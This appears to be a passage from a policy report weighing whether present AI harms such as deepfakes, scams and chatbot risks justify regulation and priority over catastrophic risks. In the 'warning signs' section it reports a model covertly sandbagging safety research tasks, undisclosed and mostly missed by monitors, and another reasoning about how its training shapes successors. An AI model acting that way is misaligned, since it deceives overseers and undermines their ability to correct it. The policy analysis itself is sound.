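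People who worry about different risks could still disagree about the details. Someone mainly concerned about extinction might keep a powerful model from the public for years, or support proposals to slow the development of such models. Someone concerned only with today's victims might release it sooner if small organisations could use it to defend themselves. The first person might also want to secure power stations and AI laboratories first, while the second might start with schools and clinics. But many of these places run the same software, so money spent on fixing PHP would serve both aims.

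## Whether present harms are enough to justify rules

Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity's survival can still want a law against nudify tools. The sufficiency claim is that present harms give such a person good enough reason. As an argument for a particular rule, it has four premises:

1. Serious harm is occurring.
2. AI adds to that harm.
3. Existing law and market incentives leave part of it unaddressed.
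4. The rule would reduce it, and the benefit would exceed the cost.

If all four are true, the rule is worth having. None of them is about extinction, so people can accept the whole argument whether they put that risk at zero or 50%.

The premise about added harm matters only for rules that single out AI. A bank refund rule is worth having if it reduces fraud at a reasonable cost, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the scammer's messages. The premise about costs and benefits matters for every rule, because a rule against a terrible harm can still fail to reduce it.

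### The argument in numbers

Suppose a takedown rule imposes losses of 100 units a year on society, counting both companies' expenses and the lawful uses people lose. If it prevents 150 units of present harm a year, its net benefit is 50 units. The probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't change this result, as long as the rule doesn't raise that probability.

Now suppose a testing rule for powerful models also costs 100 but prevents present harm worth only 60. It is 40 short, but it could still be worth having if it made a catastrophe less likely:

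net benefit = present harm prevented + (reduction in probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe) − cost

If a catastrophe would cost a million units, reducing its probability by one in 10,000 is worth 100.

| Rule | Cost | Present harm prevented | Effect on the probability of catastrophe | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown rule | 100 | 150 | None | 50 |
| Takedown rule | 100 | 150 | Up by 1 in 10,000 | −50 |
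| Testing rule | 100 | 60 | None | −40 |
| Testing rule | 100 | 60 | Down by 1 in 10,000 | 60 |

The result depends on how much the testing rule changes the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at only 0.1% should accept the rule if it would cut the risk by a tenth, while someone who puts it at 50% should still reject the rule if the figure would stay at 50%.

A rule against present harms could also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, a government might promote open-weight models so that clinics could use them to find security flaws in their systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cautiously support open releases but acknowledge that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A rule requiring banks to refund scam victims has no obvious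 effect of this kind.

Some people would approve the testing rule without putting a number on the risk. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) defends a "maximin" approach, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a technology poses a meaningful but uncertain risk of catastrophe. But maximin gives little guidance on how much to spend. If the worst case is extinction, a rule that costs 10,000 units could pass as easily as one that costs 100.

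Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk at all, because forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Under the sufficiency claim, present harms are enough to justify rules like the takedown rule, so the case for those rules doesn't depend on this dispute. Present harms alone don't justify the testing rule, so whether to adopt it still depends on whether catastrophic risk could add enough to the case.

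### How the four harms fit the argument

The case for rules is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Much of the harm probably would not occur without AI, anonymous makers are hard to punish, and the companies that supply the tools can profit from them. The main weakness is the lack of evidence that any rule reduces the total amount of harm. But an app that only undresses people in photos has so little lawful value that even a small reduction in harm could justify banning it. A ban that also covers general-purpose chatbots would have to reduce harm more to be justified, because companies may block lawful image edits to avoid penalties.

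Fraud losses are very large, but nobody knows how much AI adds to them. That weakens the case for rules aimed only at AI scams, but not the case for making banks refund victims. On the most cautious estimate, the UK's refund rule cost £4 million a year more than it saved, but it may have spared about 29,600 people a year from lasting emotional harm. Even at half that number, the rule is worth having if sparing one person that harm is worth more than about £270.

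The size of the harm from companion chatbots is uncertain. The average effects on loneliness are small, and no court has yet decided what caused the deaths in the lawsuits. The incentives are clearer, since companies can profit by keeping users talking. A ban on manipulative replies when users say goodbye would have few downsides, so modest evidence could justify it. Keeping all minors off these chatbots would need stronger evidence, because some teenagers may lose support they can't get elsewhere.

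Hacking does serious damage, and attackers are using AI for more of the work. Software makers don't bear most of the losses when a customer's system is hacked, so they have too little reason to keep fixing old products. Requiring them to fix flaws would make sense even if no attacker used AI. The case for restricting access to the strongest models is less clear, because restrictions also hinder defenders and may delay attackers by only a few months. People who give weight to catastrophic risks will find such restrictions easier to support.

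### Who makes the argument

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, base their case for regulation on present harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list deepfake pornography alongside wrongful arrests, surveillance and discrimination. They want policymakers to use solid research on such harms, and they distrust much of what AI companies publish because outsiders can't reproduce it. netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), a review of their book of the same name, reports that they also urge people to resist the industry's claim that AI is too new to regulate. Hanna and Bender call the idea of machines destroying humanity a fantasy, but their case for laws on deepfakes would hold even if they are wrong about that.

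Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing errors in facial-analysis software, uses "x-risk", usually short for existential risk, to mean the risk that concerns her, that of being "excoded" (her word for being harmed by AI systems). She also argues that companies can withdraw a technology after people have adopted it. Facebook, for example, deleted a billion faceprints, the data it used to recognise people in photos, around the time of a $650 million settlement over its collection of face data.

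Others think extinction is possible but that the case for rules doesn't depend on it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, support some research on extinction risk, but they say that governments "don't need to invoke the specter of human extinction" to fund work on AI manipulation. To address the worry that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into helping it, they propose starting with the manipulation that human scammers already carry out using AI. Defences against those scammers would help today's victims whether or not they also worked against a far more capable system.

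Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A forecast of extinction may be such a belief, but nobody can reasonably deny that the fake nudes in Almendralejo hurt girls. According to the legal website Jotwell's review of their essay, their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Tokson thinks the principle is too strict, because it would invalidate many existing laws.

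In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification for a rule if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A criminal law against sharing sexual deepfakes does none of these. A rule that makes banks refund scam victims burdens them for fraud they didn't commit, so on this test it needs a better justification, such as evidence that banks can prevent scams. An emergency order to keep a powerful model off the market could do all three.

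Some people who fear extinction also want rules on present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) say they volunteered to help create the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They argue that present and future harms have common causes: developers can't reliably make AI systems behave as intended, and competition encourages companies to release products without enough safety checks. They therefore support independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for safety research.

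These causes explain some present harms better than others. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to build a chatbot that encourages delusions. But a nudify tool does what its makers want, so better methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions wouldn't stop it.

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) take long-term risks seriously and see present-day rules as preparation for later ones. They argue that legislators can amend an existing law to deal with new threats instead of starting again. One of their examples is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company that must test whether its chatbot produces toxic replies could use similar methods to check whether it gives out dangerous information. This argument works for testing requirements but not for bank refunds, which would give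 legislators little they could adapt to new threats.

### Whether existing law is enough

Fraud and hacking were crimes long before AI, so a critic can reasonably ask why governments need new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", or the risks it adds compared with earlier computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as an example of a wider call for more evidence before governments act.

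Existing law can sometimes cover a new technology without any change. US regulators applied a 1991 law on robocalls to cloned voices. In the interview *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Bender calls laws that protect workers "a really important kind of AI regulation", and Hanna describes workers using existing privacy law to resist surveillance. In such cases, a separate AI law could add little beyond another legal definition to dispute.

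But a technology-neutral law may still be a new law. The UK's refund rule applies whether or not a scammer uses AI, and victims had no such general right before October 2024. The US Take It Down Act covers forgeries made with any software, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the image came from an AI model. The objection is a good reason to make many rules technology-neutral, but it doesn't show that new rules are unnecessary.

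Existing law also has gaps that enforcement can't fill. Before February 2026, a man in England could generally make a sexual deepfake of an adult colleague without committing a crime if he kept it to himself. In other cases the act is illegal but the victim has no practical remedy, as when the scammer is in a compound in Myanmar. Product liability law may eventually give chatbot companies clear duties, but settlements could leave the legal questions open for years. A statute can require these companies to have a crisis protocol before anyone has to sue.

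Technology-specific laws can also stay useful for longer than critics expect. The claims against Facebook were brought under a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. The legislators who wrote it could not have foreseen today's AI models, but they had identified a kind of data that people would still want to control.

### Innovation, exaggeration and free speech

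New rules can do lasting damage if lawmakers misunderstand a technology. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that companies build in a way for the government to read private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later became essential to online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they could have made everyone less secure.

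The objection is much stronger against limits on general-purpose AI models, which, like encryption, have many lawful uses, than against a ban on dedicated nudify tools, which don't. A $500,000 compliance programme is a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up with three employees out of business. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from paperwork, though a small company can still cause serious harm. They can also have a rule expire on a set date unless they renew it.

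People sometimes exaggerate AI harms. The figures linking AI to 80% or more of ransomware attacks were badly flawed, and most of the chatbot trials found small effects or none. But correcting an exaggerated estimate doesn't necessarily change the decision. In the earlier example, the takedown rule costs 100 and prevents harm worth 150, so the estimate of harm could fall by a third before the rule stopped being worthwhile. A critic therefore has to show that the error is large enough to change the decision. Official counts also miss many victims, so the true benefit could be larger.

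Free speech and privacy are harder to weigh against a rule's benefits. A court may strike down a law that does more good than harm if it restricts too much lawful speech. Many people would also refuse to give up a basic right for a modest reduction in fraud. They would consider a rule's benefits and harms only if it respected that right.

A narrower rule can often avoid the conflict. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Minnesota could similarly add an exception for consent to its nudify ban, though consent is hard to check.

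The sufficiency argument has a weakness, because a rule can be better than nothing and still be worse than a narrower rule. A broad ban that prevents harm worth 150 at a cost of 100 has a net benefit of 50. If a narrower version prevents harm worth 130 at a cost of 40, its net benefit is 90, so legislators should prefer it even though it prevents less harm.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted scams already meet the condition set by one technology executive, who said that governments shouldn't regulate AI until they see "meaningful harm that is actually happening". Arnold and Toner (2024) quote the remark in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* as an example of industry resistance. The harder question is how sure a government must be that a rule will help.

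In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard makes governments neglect harms that are hard to study. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence to the tobacco debate, in which a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for "reasonably positive evidence".

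Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a product, and process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them assess risks or report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt reporting rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

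The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard to highly committal policies, and they also call for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserve to know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

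How much evidence a government needs before adopting a rule should depend on what the rule costs. Suppose a rule will prevent harm worth 150 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. If the rule costs 100, it is worth adopting only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of working. If it costs 10, it needs only a better than one-in-15 chance. Testing each year how companion apps respond when users say goodbye is cheap, so a regulator could start with the evidence it has. Making every adult prove their age is much more expensive and also reduces privacy, so it should require stronger evidence.

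Process rules can have drawbacks, though. A detailed incident report could reveal what a suicidal teenager told a chatbot in confidence. Many of the 15 measures apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so they would miss a nudify app that a few people built from freely available software.

Governments can also design rules to make their effects easier to measure. The evaluation of the UK regulator's refund rule had no comparison group. The regulator could have created one by choosing half the payment firms at random to start six months early. Scammers might have switched to customers of the other firms, but the regulator could have checked for that too.

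### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People don't need to agree on why a rule is good before they adopt it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it has value in itself, and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can vote for the same law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to the split between people who emphasise near-term and long-term concerns about AI.

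Stix and Maas relate this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral or religious views support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. Sunstein's idea requires less agreement, since people can agree on a single decision while disagreeing about the principles behind it.

Arnold and Toner identify several AI policies that could attract this kind of support, including independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents and clear liability for harm. A parent might want incident tracking because it would show how often chatbots encourage self-harm. A researcher worried about losing control of AI might want it because it could give early warning of models evading their safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor also support adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protections, which they expect to help however AI develops.

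Agreement of this kind can help a bill pass, but it doesn't show that the bill is good. Its supporters may all underestimate a cost that falls on somebody else, such as a volunteer programmer who can't afford an audit.

The agreement can also break down when someone has to fill in the details. Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements can be brittle and that vague principles can hide differences. Two campaigners may both support "independent audits" but disagree about how an auditor should use 1,000 hours. The parent would want the auditor to run test conversations with simulated teenagers, while the researcher would want the auditor to find out whether the model can escape its developer's control.

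## Whether present harms should come before catastrophic risks

Someone could support nudify bans, bank refunds and chatbot rules without thinking that present harms should come before catastrophic risks. This priority claim needs two premises that the sufficiency claim doesn't:

1. Present harms and catastrophic risks compete for something scarce, such as attention, money or legislative time.
2. Using it on present harms does more good, or the victims of those harms have a stronger claim to it.

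The first premise holds better for some resources than for others. A legislative committee sits for a limited number of days, so a day spent on one bill is unavailable for another. Money is more flexible, because a government can raise more or take it from something unrelated to AI. Skills often don't transfer at all. An FTC lawyer who pursues websites over fake nudes, for example, would not be much use for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Banks pay most of the cost of the UK's refund rule, so the rule takes almost nothing from research on catastrophic risks.

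### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention and resources away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

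Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have also been prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. In 2024, Google took Gemini's image generation offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

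They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. This is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered, but weak evidence for distraction doesn't prove there was none. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

The claim that executives want self-regulation looks weaker now than it did in 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also proposed making companies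 wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Expensive rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't show that the companies invented the risk.

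### What happened to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

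The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI was of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of how capable AI was of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

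One result does suggest that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest.

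Reading five headlines is very different from living through years of news coverage, but evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and funders had kept supporting organisations working on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a present harm did more than extinction warnings to interest people in regulation.

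Freire and colleagues point out, however, that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. These could change even if public opinion did not. For example, a minister could move ten officials from online fraud to AI catastrophes. Researchers would need to track budgets, staff and committee time to find out whether such shifts happen.

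Present harms and catastrophic risks recently competed for legislative time in the US Senate, and present harms took priority. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and is negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks, cancelled a markup (a session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill) that he had scheduled before the August 2026 recess. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

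### The case for putting present harms first

Present harms already have victims, such as the girls in Almendralejo, who can describe what happened to them. Many people think a government owes more to someone it knows is being injured than to someone who might be injured later. This is an argument about fairness, so a larger expected number of future victims doesn't automatically defeat it.

Governments can also learn whether a remedy for a present harm works. Frontier Economics could compare scam losses before and after the UK's refund rule. If a government restricts powerful AI models and no catastrophe follows, it is much harder to tell whether the restriction prevented one.

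*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) ranks risks by the quality of the evidence and how well people can address them. El Louadi places job losses, bias and concentrated power above superintelligence, which he regards as speculative. Sexual deepfakes and scams would also rank highly on this test. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly said that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

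Present harms also have an advantage in winning public support. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would sign a petition. The six themes did not include fraud or ordinary hacking, and mental health scored poorly largely because of one unpopular message.

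The researchers also want action on catastrophic risks. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect this to create public demand for rules that reduce AI risks more generally, including the risk of extinction.

### The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, including everyone whom a deepfake law protects. It would also be irreversible, and nobody would be left to learn from it. By contrast, a scam victim may get a refund, and legislators can amend a law that fails.

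Some forecasters think there is little time to prepare. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that all its authors expect AI to become capable of replacing the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

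If short forecasts are right, dealing with present harms first could leave too little time to address catastrophic risks. The EU's new duty to fix flaws in software, for example, begins only in December 2027. Short forecasts also weaken the argument from fairness, because nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe in 2029 is alive today.

These forecasts could easily be wrong. The AI Futures Project's figures are also about AI's capabilities, and a further argument is needed to link very capable AI to catastrophe. But people buy fire insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down, and a risk likewise shouldn't get low priority only because it is speculative.

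### Whether there are warning signs

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) that was both lethal and intractable. He also argued that humans had supplied every major new idea in AI design. A year later, there is evidence of early forms of some of these things.

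In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This shows AI doing part of the work that self-improvement would require, though it is not sustained self-improvement, since people set the tasks.

Other tests found behaviour that could make AI harder to control. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as research on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose its underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. In October the safety lab Apollo Research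 reported that another model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned about how its actions during training would shape future models.

There are now warning signs, but these results don't show that a takeover is likely, because none of the models escaped human control.

### Comparing expected harm

One way to rank risks is by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by loss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. On average, they rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information as the most severe risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments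 and companies took no further precautions.

The study's support for putting catastrophic risks first is weaker than it sounds because its definition of a catastrophe is much broader than extinction. It includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At the 2025 rate, Americans would report more than $100 billion in losses from internet crime over five years, so many ordinary scams could in principle add up to the threshold. The figures are also expert opinions, and experts who agree to take part in a study of AI risks may be more worried than others.

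Saeri and colleagues cite a risk-management standard that advises organisations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. But a budget should also reflect how much harm extra spending would prevent. If nobody knows how to reduce a large risk, spending more on it may achieve little.

Suppose a government has $10 million to spend. A crisis service would save 50 lives. The same money spent on testing powerful AI models would reduce the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives on average, so testing looks far better. If the true reduction is one in a billion, testing would save only eight lives on average, and the crisis service is better.

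The testing programme and the crisis service are equally valuable if testing reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in 160 million. The government could not determine by experiment whether its programme achieves more or less than that. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for testing, while giving extra weight to people already in danger would favour the crisis service.

The government can also fund both. The first few specialists hired to test models will probably each find more problems than the thousandth, and the same is true of staff who investigate sexual deepfakes. When both fields are short of people, splitting the money can do more good than giving it all to the higher priority.

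### The White House framework

Politicians often decide these priorities by bargaining. In the United States, much of this bargaining is over preemption, where federal law displaces state law. In summer 2025 Congress nearly barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the provision had faced a backlash from state attorneys general, consumer groups and legislators in both parties. House Republicans later failed to add a similar ban to a defence bill.

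The White House (2026) published a framework in March that calls on Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Its recommendations on present harms would require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and would have the government do more to combat AI impersonation scams. Its main recommendation on catastrophic risks is that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models.

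States could still enforce "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". The dispute is over whether this exception covers laws written specifically for AI. Kraus (2026) explains in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that a law of general applicability can mean one that covers AI only incidentally, such as an ordinary ban on child abuse images. On that reading, Congress could override state child-safety laws aimed at AI.

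The words "particular laws to protect children" suggest a broader exception. So does President Trump's December 2025 order, which called for the framework and said it must not propose displacing lawful state AI laws on child safety. Some of the laws discussed earlier would fare very differently under the two readings.

| State law | Exception covers only general laws | Exception also covers AI-specific laws |
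|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud laws | Safe | Safe |
| California's chatbot rules for children | At risk | Probably safe |
| Minnesota's nudify ban | At risk | Unclear |
| California's SB 53, on safety plans for advanced AI | At risk | At risk |

Even on the broader reading, it is unclear whether Minnesota's ban would survive, because the framework would also stop states from penalising AI developers when other people use their models unlawfully. SB 53 is at risk on both readings because its safety plans govern how companies develop AI, though Kraus thinks its incident-reporting rules are less likely to be targeted.

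Supporters of preemption say that 50 sets of rules would slow innovation. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also argue that AI risks don't stop at state lines. This is a better argument for national rules on how companies train models than for national rules on how people use them. A company can't easily train a separate model for each state, but it can apply stricter age checks in California than in Texas. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told Law360 that preemption was the framework's only "tough and meaningfully binding provision".

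### Where federal legislation stands

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Development and use can be hard to separate. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists a California watermarking law among those the draft would partly displace. AI makers build watermarks into their tools, but the watermarks could help people recognise deepfakes and cloned voices.

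The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports. In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It would make the largest developers publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

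Cruz's Senate bill, which he is negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and none of these proposals appears to have become law. The terms may change again because Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress in January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026).

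### Whether rules on present harms help or replace later ones

Testing requirements adopted for present harms could make later rules easier to write, as Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue. Bank refunds and takedown requests would help much less. Reducing present harms might also lower existential risk directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms could make other dangers worse. For example, people who have seen many convincing fakes might ignore a genuine warning about a pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

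Rules on present harms can also be traded for limits on other rules. Under the White House framework, children would gain some federal protections, but states would lose the power to regulate AI development, and Congress would create no new regulator to take over. The Senate draft could make the opposite trade, adding federal rules on catastrophic risks but overriding state laws against present harms. How many of those state laws would survive depends on the exceptions, so campaigners for either cause have to read the preemption clause as carefully as the rest of the bill.

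Legislators don't always have to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2025 California passed both SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from frontier AI models.
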